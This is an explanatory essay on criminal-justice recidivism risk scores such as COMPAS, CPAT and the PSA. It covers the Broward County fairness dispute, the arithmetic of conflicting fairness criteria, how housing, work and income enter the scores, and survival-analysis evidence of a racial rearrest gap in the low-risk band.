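# Housing, work, food and recidivism risk scores: what changing the algorithm can and cannot fix

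## What is a recidivism risk score, and what does it mean to call one unfair?

A recidivism risk score is a number that estimates how likely a person is to return to crime after an arrest or after release from custody. Judges, prison staff, parole boards and probation officers in the United States consult these scores when deciding whom to release before trial, how long a sentence should be and how closely to supervise someone. No agency sees every crime, so the designers of these tools use a new arrest or conviction as the measure of a return to crime, though an arrest is an imperfect record of what a person has done.

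In data from Florida, New York and the federal courts, Black people receive higher risk scores on average than White people. Critics call this bias in the tools, while defenders say the scores reflect a real difference in rearrest rates. Others argue that much of the problem is unequal access to housing, steady work, food and support services, so a better model alone could not make the system fair. Almost all the evidence on this question comes from the United States.

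### From questions to a band

With the simplest tools, an official scores a person on a fixed list of items, such as age and earlier convictions, adds up the points and looks up which risk band the total falls in. For men in US federal prisons, the Bureau of Prisons' *Cut points used when calculating an inmates Risk of Recidivism* sets the general scale's bands at 10 points or fewer for minimum risk, 11 to 30 for low, 31 to 43 for medium and 44 or more for high. The cut points for women are different, and their high band starts at 50. A prison that treats people according to their band will therefore treat a man with 31 points differently from a man with 30.

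COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is the instrument at the centre of the fairness debate. Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, first developed it in 1998. COMPAS Core, the tool described in equivant's *Practitioner's Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019), is part of a software suite with modules for pretrial, jail, probation, prison, parole and community corrections. The questionnaire has 137 items, some of which defendants answer and some of which staff take from criminal records. Most of these items do not affect the risk score. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a 2018 reply to a critical article, they measure needs that staff might address, and only six inputs produce the risk estimate.

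A linear equation turns those inputs into a raw score, which means little by itself. According to Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), the software compares the raw score with those of a norm group, a reference sample of people from prisons, jails and probation. Northpointe ranked the norm group's scores and divided them into ten parts of roughly equal size, numbered 1 to 10. In a composite norm group of 7,381 people, raw scores for general recidivism ranged from −2.84 to 1.87. The fourth part ended at −0.40 and the fifth at −0.20, so someone with a raw score of −0.30 gets a 5. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

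A COMPAS score is a rank. A 5 places a person a little below the middle of the norm group, and only follow-up can show how often people with a 5 are arrested again. New York State's Division of Criminal Justice Services (DCJS) followed people on probation and found new arrests for 16.9% of the low band, 32.7% of the medium band and 53.8% of the high band. The AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who was arrested again had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not, was 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. In Broward County, Florida, roughly three in ten White defendants and more than a third of Black defendants in the low band had a new arrest within two years. The two populations were different, but the comparison suggests that "low" does not correspond to a fixed rate of re-arrest.

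### The Broward County dispute

Broward County, which includes Fort Lauderdale, used COMPAS mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation of the county's scores that opened with two arrests. Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old Black woman, and a friend had grabbed a child's bicycle and scooter worth $80 in total. Borden scored 8. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old White man who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted tools worth $86.35. He scored 3. Two years later Prater was in prison for a warehouse break-in and Borden had no new charges. *Machine Bias* also listed nine states, among them Arizona, Virginia and Wisconsin, whose judges received risk assessments at sentencing.

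Two people cannot establish a pattern, so the case rested mainly on the statistics in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters obtained the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, and searched county records up to April 2016 for new arrests. Their error tables cover 7,214 people and treat medium and high scores together as "higher risk". Of 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest within two years, 805 had a higher-risk score, a false positive rate of 45%. For White defendants, the rate was 23% (349 of 1,488). Among defendants who did have a new arrest, the opposite error was more common for White defendants, 48% of whom had scored low, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

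Northpointe replied that this was the wrong test. It argued that a court needs to know how often people with a high score are rearrested, and that COMPAS treated the races alike on that measure. ProPublica's own tables give this some support, since 63% of Black and 59% of White defendants with a higher-risk score were rearrested. In September 2016 Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp independently took up this defence in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, though without endorsing COMPAS, and compared rearrest rates within each score band. In the low band, 29% of White and 35% of Black defendants were rearrested, compared with 53% and 56% in the medium band and 73% and 75% in the high band. This property is called calibration, which means that people with the same score are rearrested at the same rate whatever their group.

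Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had combined medium scores with high ones, and that Northpointe had built the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. The first objection is weak, because when ProPublica counted only high scores, Black defendants were three times as likely as White defendants to be wrongly labeled high risk. The second is fair, but it is a criticism of Broward County, which scored these people before trial.

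Both sides missed a flaw in the data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) points out that ProPublica dropped people assessed after 1 April 2014 who had no new arrest, because two years had not yet passed, but kept 998 people assessed after that date who had been rearrested. This inflated the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

| Share of defendants | Black, ProPublica | White, ProPublica | Black, Barenstein | White, Barenstein |
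|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% | 43% | 30% |
| Higher-risk score, among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among those with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% | 28% | 49% |
| New arrest, among those with a higher-risk score | 63% | 59% | 55% | 49% |
| New arrest, among those with a low score | 35% | 29% | 27% | 22% |

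The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people without a new arrest, and the error did not affect those people. The correction slightly weakens the defence but does not remove the basic conflict. On the corrected figures, 55% of Black and 49% of White defendants with a higher-risk score were rearrested, so the scores are less well calibrated than Northpointe had reported. There may be further problems with the data, as *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) describes numerous measurement biases and errors in pretrial data sets of this kind.

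### Why both sides' numbers can be right

The conflict is arithmetical. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, wrote it as an identity that holds for any tool that sorts people into two labels, lower and higher risk:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group with a new arrest in the follow-up period. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people labelled higher risk who have a new arrest. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with a new arrest who were labelled lower risk. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without a new arrest who were labelled higher risk.

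The formula follows from counting people. In a group of N people, pN have a new arrest, and the tool correctly flags pN × (1−FNR) of them. If a share PPV of all flags is correct, there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying this ratio by the number of correct flags gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1−p)N people with no new arrest gives the false positive rate.

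A tool can have the same PPV (0.6) and FNR (0.4) for two groups of 1,000 people and still have different false positive rates. In the first group, the base rate is 50%. The tool flags 300 of the 500 people who will have a new arrest, and because 60% of flags are correct, it also wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people who won't. The false positive rate is 40%. In the second group, the base rate is 30%. The tool correctly flags 180 of the 300 people who will have a new arrest and wrongly flags 120 of the 700 who won't, so the false positive rate is 17%. The difference comes entirely from the base rates, since the tool doesn't use race and no one has adjusted a cutoff to favor either group.

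In the Broward data, ProPublica's base rates, PPVs and false negative rates for each race give the false positive rates the identity predicts, apart from rounding. Chouldechova also calculated that lowering the Black false positive rate to the White one, while holding PPV at 59% for both groups, would require the false negative rate for Black defendants to rise from 28% to around 70%. The tool would then miss most of the Black defendants who reoffend.

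A score that is calibrated at every level can still have unequal PPV at a given cutoff if the groups' scores are distributed differently above it. The conflict arises with either property. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a more general version for scores with many levels in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Unless the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect, a score that is calibrated in each group cannot also have the same average in both groups among people who are rearrested and the same average in both groups among those who are not.

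The case for judging fairness by false positive rates is that they measure how often people who would not have been arrested again are labeled high risk. Chouldechova showed that if a high-risk label adds a fixed penalty, the difference between two groups in the average extra penalty for these people is that penalty times the difference in false positive rates. If a high-risk label meant ten more days in jail, then at Broward's rates, Black defendants with no new arrest would serve about two days more on average than their White counterparts, even if every score were perfectly calibrated.

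Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), however, argue in *Designing Equitable Algorithms* that forcing error rates to match can hurt everyone. Their example is diabetes screening, which they consider worthwhile above a 1.5% risk. At that threshold, screening misses 1.7% of White patients who have diabetes and under 0.1% of Asian patients who do. Equalising the two rates means testing White patients with a risk as low as 0.9%, who can expect to be worse off for it, and turning away Asian patients with a risk as high as 2.5%. I find no error in either argument. They rest on different values, and the conflict between them would largely disappear if the base rates were the same, which is why housing and work matter here.

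### Two different gaps

Arguments about social conditions often confuse two racial gaps. The score gap is the difference in scores between racial groups. In ProPublica's tables, 59% of Black defendants and 35% of White defendants had a medium or high score, a gap of 24 percentage points. The rearrest gap at equal score is the racial difference in rearrest rates among people with the same rating. In the same county, it was two to six percentage points, depending on the score band.

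The same two gaps appear in New York City, in different proportions. *Beyond the Algorithm* (Picard, Watkins and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool built only for research and applied to more than 175,000 people arrested in 2015. Its nine items covered criminal history, the current case, age and sex, but not housing or jobs. Its AUC was between 0.72 and 0.74 for Black, Hispanic and White defendants. Yet it put 37% of Black, 29% of Hispanic and 18% of White defendants in the top two of its five bands, with false positive rates of 23%, 17% and 10%. Rearrest rates, in the same order, were nearly equal in the highest band (72%, 71% and 70%) but far apart in the moderate one (39%, 33% and 26%).

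The gap in scores depends on the factors the tool counts. Picard and colleagues trace it mostly to longer criminal records, which may reflect old inequalities, heavier policing of some neighbourhoods or biased decisions by officials. The gap in rearrest rates among people with the same score depends instead on factors the tool leaves out. Unstable housing could contribute to both gaps. Before an arrest, it may help to lengthen someone's record and so raise their score. After release, it may make a new arrest more likely for them than for others with the same score.

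Fixing one gap can widen the other. Suppose a tool ignores housing, members of one group more often leave jail with nowhere to live, and homelessness makes a new arrest more likely. That group will then be arrested more often than its scores predict. Adding a housing item would shrink the gap in rearrest rates at equal scores but widen the gap in scores, because people who still have nowhere to live would now score higher.

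### The argument in three claims

In *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025) followed the Broward defendants over time and found a rearrest gap between groups with equal scores in the low band, which became detectable after about nine months. They name unequal access to stable housing, employment and social support as one possible explanation, and they call for policy that goes beyond refining algorithms. The data record scores, criminal histories and new arrests, so the test can show that something besides the score matters, but not that it is housing.

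Put more boldly than they put it, the argument has three steps:

1. Social conditions (access to housing, work, food, income and support services, and the neighbourhood a person lives in) drive part of the racial gaps.
2. Changing the score cannot remove that part.
3. Fairness therefore requires changing the conditions.

The claim that social conditions drive the gaps is causal. It requires housing or work to be a mediator, a condition through which racial inequality leads to rearrest. If people who lose their homes are arrested more often only because addiction, for example, causes both, then addiction is a confounder and giving them housing would not lower their risk of arrest.

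The limits of the score depend on which gap one means. A court could immediately close the score gap by setting a different cutoff for each race, though it would lose accuracy and probably face a constitutional challenge. Editing the items does not by itself lower anyone's chance of a new arrest. A score could do that only by changing what happens to people. If a probation office used it to decide who gets help, for instance, any reduction in arrests would come from the help.

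The conclusion about fairness depends on a moral premise as well as the facts. Someone who thinks calibration is enough to make a score fair could accept that housing drives rearrest without changing that view. Someone who cares about false positive rates has more reason to want the base rates to converge. Even then, "requires" is a strong word, since it rules out the possibility that courts could do most of the good by attaching milder consequences to a high score.

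## How do housing, work and money enter a risk score?

Social conditions can raise a person's risk score in two ways. Staff may ask about housing, work or money and add points for certain answers. Social conditions can also affect the score indirectly, through the criminal record. Someone who loses a home may miss a court date because the notice went to the old address, and the missed date adds points even if the tool doesn't ask about housing. Van Eijk (2020), in *Inclusion and Exclusion Through Risk-Based Justice*, concludes that almost all standard tools work in one of these ways and that many work in both.

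### Questions about home, work and money

The Canadian psychologists Andrews and Bonta developed the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), the most common risk tool in American jurisdictions in the 2010s. In *Socioeconomic marginality in sentencing*, van Eijk (2017) counted 15 socioeconomic items among the LSI-R's 54. Ten concern education and employment, two concern money and three concern housing. They include whether the person has ever worked for a full year, relies on social assistance or has unsatisfactory housing. The Dutch tool RISc has 15 socioeconomic items out of 62, including debts, unemployment and a history of homelessness. In the violence predictor of OASys, the British assessment system, socioeconomic items account for 10 of 100 points.

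Those shares run from a tenth to just over a quarter, but they are only a rough guide to the items' influence, because designers often give some items more weight than others. A single item can matter a great deal to someone near a cutoff. OxRec, a tool from Sweden, includes disposable income. Van Eijk cites researchers who tried its online calculator and found that changing a person's income from medium to low could be enough to raise the result from low to medium risk, or from medium to high.

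COMPAS includes many questions about housing, work and money. Northpointe's *Measurement & Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) lists the questions behind each scale. "How often have you moved in the last twelve months?" counts towards the failure-to-appear score, which estimates whether a defendant will miss court. Nine of that score's 18 questions concern the person's home, phone or living companions. "Do you have a job?" is one of twelve questions on a school and work scale, which counts towards the general and violent recidivism scores. "How often do you have trouble paying bills?" is on a financial scale that counts towards none of these three scores. Staff use that scale to plan help, such as advice on food stamps.

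equivant's statement that only six inputs produce the risk estimate is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, since one input can be a whole scale. Severson (2026), in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a study of a New Mexico jail, lists five inputs to the violence score, and one of them is the scale on school and work. The company keeps the weights secret, so outsiders cannot work out exactly how much losing a job adds.

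If Broward County's version followed the 2009 design, its recidivism scores included work and schooling but not housing. In that case, housing is one of the omitted factors that could explain the county's gap in rearrest rates among people with the same score.

### A worked example from Colorado

The points in Colorado's pretrial tool are public, so anyone can calculate how much a phone or a home changes a defendant's score. The Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool (CPAT) estimates whether a defendant released before trial will face a new charge or miss court. Its designers studied 2,000 defendants in ten counties and cut 177 variables to 12 items (Terranova and Ward, 2020, *Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool Validation Study*). They based each item's points on the marginal increase in pretrial misconduct (Stanford Law School, 2019).

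The Pretrial Justice Institute's *Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool (CPAT) Administration, Scoring, and Reporting Manual, Version 1* (2013) sets a maximum of 82 points. Having no home phone or cell phone adds 5 points, not owning one's home adds 4, and not contributing to the rent or mortgage adds 9. Together, these add up to 18 points, compared with 10 for a past prison sentence. A total of 0 to 17 puts a person in Category 1, the lowest risk, and 18 to 37 in Category 2.

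The table applies the 2013 rules to four people. All four are under arrest for the first time and have no other risk factor on the list.

| Situation | Phone | Home | Housing costs | Total | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns a home and pays the mortgage, has a phone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rents and pays the rent, has a phone | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Lives rent-free with a relative, has a phone | 0 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 1 |
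| Has no phone and nowhere to live | 5 | 4 | 9 | 18 | 2 |

The homeowner and the homeless person have the same record but fall into different categories. In the manual's figures, 91% of Category 1 defendants had no new charge and 95% came to court, compared with 80% and 85% in Category 2. Staff would report the Category 2 rates to the judge for the homeless defendant. A homeowner with a phone could also reach 18 points by having another case pending (13 points) and an active warrant (5 points), and the judge would hear the same rates for that person as for the homeless defendant.

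The scoring rules are also harsher than the item names suggest. Staff give the full 9 points to someone who lives with family and buys the food but pays no rent, to someone staying in a hotel, and to anyone whose answer they cannot establish. Under the 2013 manual, a renter scores the same 4 points on the home item as a person sleeping on the street. Terranova and Ward, using a 2015 manual, list owning and renting together at 0 points, which would lower the renter's total in the table to 0 and leave the other three totals unchanged.

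For people with longer records, the effect depends on how close they are to a cutoff. Someone first arrested at 18 (15 points) who has served a jail sentence (4) and a prison sentence (10) scores 29 if they have a phone and a home of their own, which puts them in Category 2. Without a phone or housing, they score 47, which is in Category 3. Without the prison sentence, the same 18 points would take them from 19 to 37, and they would stay in Category 2.

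Scoring these items would be sound prediction if the points matched the actual risk. Homelessness, for example, might raise the chance of a missed hearing as much as a pending case does. But the evidence that the points are accurate is modest. When Terranova and Ward checked the tool against 3,386 cases from 2015 and 2016, its AUC for a new arrest or a missed court date was 0.58, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance. The revised tool they recommended has no phone or housing items, but it still gives 2 of its 20 points to a defendant who is neither employed nor studying.

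### Scores that leave out income

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is the best-known attempt to avoid items about housing, work and money altogether. *The Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, a fact sheet on the California courts' website, lists income, education, home address, employment and race among the things the assessment leaves out. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed the tool from about 750,000 cases. Four states (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) use it statewide, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), a project that helps courts adopt it.

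APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists the nine factors that remain: the person's age at the current arrest, whether the current offence is violent, any pending charge, past misdemeanour convictions, past felony convictions, past violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed dates, and any past sentence to incarceration. Different combinations of these factors produce a score for missing court, a score for a new arrest, and a warning flag for a new violent arrest.

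Unstable housing can raise a person's risk scores even if the scores don't include a question about housing. Suppose the police arrest two people for the same minor theft and a judge releases both. One has a permanent address and comes to court. The other moves between friends' sofas, so they never see the letter about the hearing and miss it. If the police arrest both again a year later, the missed hearing raises the second person's scores for missing court and for being arrested again. After two years, it counts only towards the score for missing court.

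Van Eijk argues that criminal-history items are skewed by class and race because police and prosecutors concentrate on poor and minority neighbourhoods. A person who lives where officers make more stops is more likely to have an arrest or conviction on file than someone who behaves the same way elsewhere. The PSA uses age at the current arrest, but several other tools use age at first arrest, so an early arrest in a heavily policed neighbourhood can raise a person's score for life. On the CPAT, a first arrest at 19 or younger adds 15 points to every later assessment, while a first arrest at 35 or older adds none.

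It is hard to say how much housing, work and money contribute to a score, because a criminal record also reflects what a person did. Separating their influence from the person's conduct would take data on offences that never led to an arrest. Leaving out housing and work does not by itself close the score gap, which was wide even for New York City's research tool.

Judges can still consider these subjects when the score leaves them out. APPR notes that judges using the PSA typically also see information about a defendant's housing, employment and family ties. A judge who regards a homeless defendant as a bad risk can act on that view regardless of the score.

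### Why designers include these items

A risk factor is static if it cannot change and dynamic if it can. The Congressional Research Service (2015) gives age at first arrest and employment status as respective examples. Housing and income are also dynamic. Almost everything in the PSA is static, apart from the person's age.

Risk tools have included socioeconomic items from the start. The sociologist Ernest Burgess built the first American tool in the 1920s, and parole officials in Illinois used it. It included a prisoner's work record and "social types" such as the "hobo" and the "ne'er-do-well". *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) traces the early tools to eugenic criminology. Later designers often relied only on static factors, which a programme cannot change. Andrews and Bonta objected that such tools gave staff nothing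 to work on. Their LSI-R brought the socioeconomic items back as "criminogenic needs", meaning problems that lead to crime and that a programme might fix.

Designers had two reasons to include these factors. The first was that they predict reoffending. People without stable work or housing reoffend more often, and van Eijk, though a critic, accepts that the evidence generally supports this, but notes that some validation studies are inconclusive. If these factors improve a forecast, the argument goes, leaving them out is irresponsible because a better forecast might help prevent a crime.

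Housing and work items were also included to guide treatment. Northpointe's guide suggests that staff consider referring people who score high for residential instability to subsidised housing, and arrange job training for those who score high for problems with school and work. Because these items can change over time, someone who finds a flat and a job can score lower on the LSI-R at the next assessment. The PSA would still count that person's old convictions, and the flat and job would affect their score only later, by helping them avoid new convictions and missed hearings.

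The treatment argument holds only if the factor causes rearrest, which the prediction argument does not require. Van Eijk reports that Monahan and Skeem, who broadly defend risk assessment, concede that it is uncertain whether socioeconomic items are causes. The items come before reoffending and can change, but no one has run the rigorous randomised trials that would show that changing them lowers the risk. The criminal record may be a confounder, since it predicts rearrest and many employers and landlords turn away people who have one. Only trials of housing and employment programmes, not the weights in a risk score, can settle the question.

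### The objection that this punishes poverty

American officials once tried to keep these factors out of sentencing. Van Eijk, citing a 1987 article by the legal scholar Michael Tonry, reports that Minnesota's 1980 sentencing guidelines and the federal Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 both ruled out factors such as education, employment record and income because of their "socially skewed impact". The federal parole system also removed such factors from its Salient Factor Score, a tool for deciding when to release prisoners. The 1973 version included education, employment and family circumstances. Tonry (2014), in *Legal and Ethical Issues in the Prediction of Recidivism*, shows that only employment remained in the 1976 version and that it too had gone by 1991. The US Parole Commission had decided that such items were so closely correlated with race that using them would be unjust to Black prisoners.

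Items about housing, work and money returned with tools like the LSI-R, whose designers meant them to guide treatment. Courts then began to use these or similar tools in sentencing. By 2014, courts in at least twenty states were using risk scores in some or all sentencing decisions (Starr, 2014, *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*). An answer that a case worker might use to help someone find a flat could now also contribute to a longer prison sentence.

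Starr, a law professor, calls adding points for poverty overt discrimination. Few judges would say openly that a defendant should serve more time for being poor, but she argues that the technical language of risk lets them give poor defendants more time without saying so. Van Eijk calls it a "built-in bias" because the extra points are part of the design and would be there even if everyone read the questions correctly and applied them fairly.

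She also argues that the effect reinforces itself even if poverty does predict reoffending. Suppose a court sentences 1,000 people, half of them unemployed, to twelve months each. Each group then makes up half of the prison population. If the risk score adds three months to each unemployed person's sentence, the unemployed share rises to about 56%. Time in prison makes it harder to find work afterwards, so more of those who come back to court will be unemployed and will get the longer sentence. Van Eijk's article is conceptual and does not measure sentences, so it explains how a gap could grow but not how fast.

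Tonry objects to using facts about a person's job or home in sentencing, because punishment should be in proportion to the crime and those facts don't make the crime any worse. Monahan and Skeem answer that blame and risk are separate questions, and that a court can settle blame at conviction and consider risk at sentencing. Van Eijk doubts that people can keep the two apart in practice. I think she is right to, because the person serving the extra months experiences them as punishment whatever the court calls them.

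Critics give different reasons why poverty should not lengthen a sentence. One is that people do not choose to be poor. Andrews and Bonta justified their items partly by arguing that education and work are achievements, unlike the class a person is born into, but van Eijk replies that schooling and income still depend heavily on one's parents. Another reason, which Tonry also gives, is that people do choose how to live, and a free society should not penalise lawful choices about work or where to live. The two arguments are compatible if neither bad luck nor a lawful choice deserves punishment.

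Tonry would still let a court count a steady job in someone's favour, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of his position. People without jobs would then serve longer sentences than people with jobs for the same crime, and the racial pattern that worried the Parole Commission would return.

The objection looks weaker legally. Starr believes that the practice violates the constitutional right to equal protection, and she points out that the Supreme Court has condemned treating poverty as a predictor of recidivism. Tonry agrees with her about the ethics but thinks an equal protection challenge is very unlikely to succeed, because a government need only show a rational basis for using most factors other than race, religion and gender. Hamilton (2015), in *Risk-needs assessment*, argues that such tools could survive even the strictest form of review if the statistics behind them were strong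 enough. In 2010, Indiana's Supreme Court endorsed the use of such tools in sentencing.

Starr's practical arguments do not depend on the Constitution. She argues that the scores are too imprecise about individuals to justify unequal treatment, but that objection also applies to criminal history, so it is not by itself a reason to remove only the questions about work or housing. Her claim that the socioeconomic items add little predictive power is a stronger argument against them, because if it is true, a court could drop them with almost no loss of public safety. She also notes that a judge needs to know how a particular sentence would change the risk that a person reoffends, which the scores do not measure. A judge cannot tell from a high score whether another year in prison would make someone with no home and no job less likely to commit a new crime, or more likely because work and housing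 would be even harder to find.

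## Do people with the same risk score face the same chance of rearrest?

In Broward County, people with the same COMPAS score had nearly the same chance of rearrest, though Black defendants were rearrested slightly more often than White defendants in every score band. Researchers disagree about how much to conclude from that difference. Chouldechova plotted the rearrest rate at each of the ten scores and concluded that COMPAS appeared to meet the calibration condition well. *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023) reanalyzed the data across the whole range of scores instead of at a single cutoff, and found a calibration difference small enough to be due to chance.

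The outcome in both analyses is whether a person was arrested again within two years. Han and colleagues also used the date of the arrest to estimate when the races begin to differ. Their October 2026 revision applies a stricter test and puts the start of the gap about two months later than their first version, posted in April 2025.

### Records that stop early

A researcher who counts arrests within two years must decide how to treat people with shorter records. ProPublica's criminal records end on 1 April 2016, so a defendant assessed in the last days of 2014 has only fifteen months of follow-up. For other people, follow-up ends early because they return to custody for something other than a new crime, such as missing a probation meeting. Statisticians call these records censored, meaning that the person went at least a known number of days without a new arrest, but what would have happened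 next is unknown.

Suppose a court releases 100 people. In the first month 10 have a new arrest, and then 20 others return to custody for missed meetings. In the second month 7 of the remaining 70 have a new arrest. Dividing 17 arrests by 100 people gives 17%, which is too low because 20 people had no chance to be arrested in the second month. Leaving those 20 out gives 17 out of 80, or 21%, which is too high because it ignores the month they got through without a new arrest. Survival analysis, a method first used to study deaths, estimates the chance of avoiding a new arrest in each period among the people still free, then multiplies those chances. Here the chance is 90% in each month, so the chance of getting through both is 81% and the estimated rearrest rate is 19%. Repeating this for every date gives a survival curve, the share of people still free of a new arrest after any number of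 days.

The method also avoids ProPublica's mistake with the two-year file, because it counts people assessed late for as long as their records last. Barenstein used these curves to find that 34% of the full set of 10,331 people had a new arrest by the two-year mark, compared with 46% in the faulty file.

Survival analysis can correct only for recorded interruptions. Barenstein notes that the Florida records may not include crimes committed in other states, and that some people may have died. Anyone who moved away would look like someone who was not rearrested. If White defendants left Florida more often than Black defendants, part of any racial gap would come from the missing records.

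### The causal diagram

Han and colleagues begin with a diagram of what affects what, with five variables: race, the COMPAS band (low, medium or high), context, the time until a new arrest, and the time until a return to custody without a new crime. The band, which they treat as a stand-in for the decisions that courts base on the score, affects both of these times. Context means everything else around a person that might matter, including institutions and living conditions. It can also affect both times and can differ by race.

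Han and colleagues' diagram has no arrow directly from race to a new arrest, so they assume that race affects rearrest only through the band or through context. This is a mild assumption as long as context is broad enough. If police stop Black pedestrians more often than White ones, for example, context has to include those stops for the assumption to hold.

They then define fairness with a thought experiment. Take two people who are identical except for the race that others perceive them to be, and put them in the same band. Interventional racial parity holds if both have the same chance of remaining free of a new arrest at every date. In symbols, with T for the time until a new arrest, the condition is

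P(T > t | do(race = Black), band) = P(T > t | do(race = White), band), for every t.

The "do" means that the formula describes what would happen if someone could change a person's race, which is different from comparing Black people with White people as they are. Nobody can carry out this intervention, so the next step is to find a condition that can be checked in ordinary records.

That condition comes from their null hypothesis, which is that context has no direct effect on the time to a new arrest or to a return to custody. If this is true, the arrows from context to both events disappear, and the only remaining path from race to a new arrest goes through the band. Among people in the same band, race then gives no further information about when they will be arrested, so the survival curves of Black and White defendants must coincide. Interventional racial parity also holds. If the curves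 differ by more than chance allows, the null hypothesis is false.

A false null hypothesis does not imply that parity fails. Suppose that unstable housing raises everyone's risk of arrest equally, and that Black defendants more often have unstable housing because their families have less wealth. The two survival curves would differ. But changing how others perceive one defendant's race on the day of release would not change that defendant's housing, and perhaps not the chance of arrest either. Whether parity holds in this case depends on whether a change of race is taken to include a change in housing. The test is therefore much more direct evidence about whether something besides the score matters than about whether anyone is discriminating.

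### The log-rank test and the shuffle

Han and colleagues compare two survival curves with the log-rank test, which works through the follow-up one date at a time. Suppose that on some day 1,000 Black and 1,500 White defendants in the low band are still under observation with no new arrest, and that 5 of them are arrested that day. If race made no difference, arrests would be proportional to the size of each group, so about 2 of the 5 would be Black defendants. If 3 are, the excess is 1. The test adds up these excesses and shortfalls over all dates, squares the total and divides it by the variance expected by chance. If the curves were really the same, a result above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time.

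The result is reliable only if people who return to custody are as likely to be arrested as others in their band. That is doubtful, because someone with no fixed address may be more likely both to miss a probation meeting and to be arrested for a new offence. The test also treats arrests as independent, although the police sometimes arrest two people for the same incident.

Running the test at every date also raises the chance of a false alarm. A single test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty, but fourteen independent tests would give at least one about half the time. Tests on successive days share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

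The revision corrects for this with a permutation test. The researchers randomly shuffle the race labels among people in the same band, which removes any real link between race and arrest, and rerun the tests. Repeating this many times shows how large a difference chance alone can produce when they test every date. The real difference counts as significant only if it is unusually large compared with the differences in the shuffled data.

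### A gap in the low band

The analysis covers 8,690 Black and White defendants whom Broward County assessed before trial in 2013 and 2014. In the low band, Black defendants had new arrests sooner and more often than White defendants. A difference this large would turn up in about one in 2,000 shuffled data sets (p = 0.0005). The gap between the two groups' curves was 6.5 percentage points at its widest and was statistically detectable from day 270. Neither the medium band (p = 0.41) nor the high band (p = 0.66) showed a significant difference.

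The paper also estimates a hazard ratio of 1.25 between Black and White defendants in the low band, with a confidence interval from 1.09 to 1.43. This means that, among defendants with no new arrest so far, Black defendants were about 25% more likely than White ones to be arrested at any given moment. The share of Black defendants who get through two years without a new arrest is the White share raised to the power of 1.25. If the White share is 78%, the Black share is 0.78 to the power of 1.25, or about 73%. These shares match those in Barenstein's corrected table.

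The low-band result held up in three further checks. In one, Han and colleagues compared people with the same score from 1 to 10, because the low band contains four different scores and White defendants' scores cluster towards the bottom of the scale. If most White defendants in the band had a 1 or a 2 and most Black defendants a 3 or a 4, the band would show a gap even if each score were perfectly calibrated. The gap persisted among people with identical scores. It also persisted when the researchers slightly altered the scores, which makes it less likely that the result depends on small errors in them.

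The remaining check was a competing-risks analysis of returns to custody. The log-rank test treats people who go back into custody as if they might otherwise have been arrested at the usual rate. The competing-risks analysis instead counts a return to custody as a separate outcome and estimates what share of people had a new arrest first. The racial gap in the low band also remained in this analysis, so it does not seem to come from the treatment of interrupted records.

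Errors in matching people to their records probably weaken the result more than they inflate it. ProPublica linked scores to criminal records by name and date of birth and found wrong matches in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. Random mismatches make two groups look more alike. Mismatches could create a gap only if they were more common for one race.

The gap was already visible in 2016, when ProPublica fitted a Cox model, which estimates hazard ratios, to nearly the same defendants. Its coefficient for Black defendants in the low band was 0.279, or a hazard ratio of 1.32. Han and colleagues add the three checks, a date, and a test that allows for repeated looks at the data.

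### Does the gap begin at nine months?

In the earlier version, Han and colleagues suggested that factors such as housing and employment may accumulate and worsen the risk of rearrest over time. For example, a person might leave jail with some savings and a relative to stay with, then lose both within months. This is plausible, but the fact that the gap became detectable only after nine months is weak evidence for it, because a gap that existed from the first day would also take months to detect.

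The precision of a hazard ratio depends on the number of arrests. With two groups of about equal size, as in Broward's low band, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is about 2/√d, where d is the number of arrests so far. An estimated ratio of 1.25 is significant at the 5% level only if its logarithm, 0.223, is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which requires about 310 arrests. With that many arrests, a study would still miss a true ratio of 1.25 half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time requires about 630 arrests.

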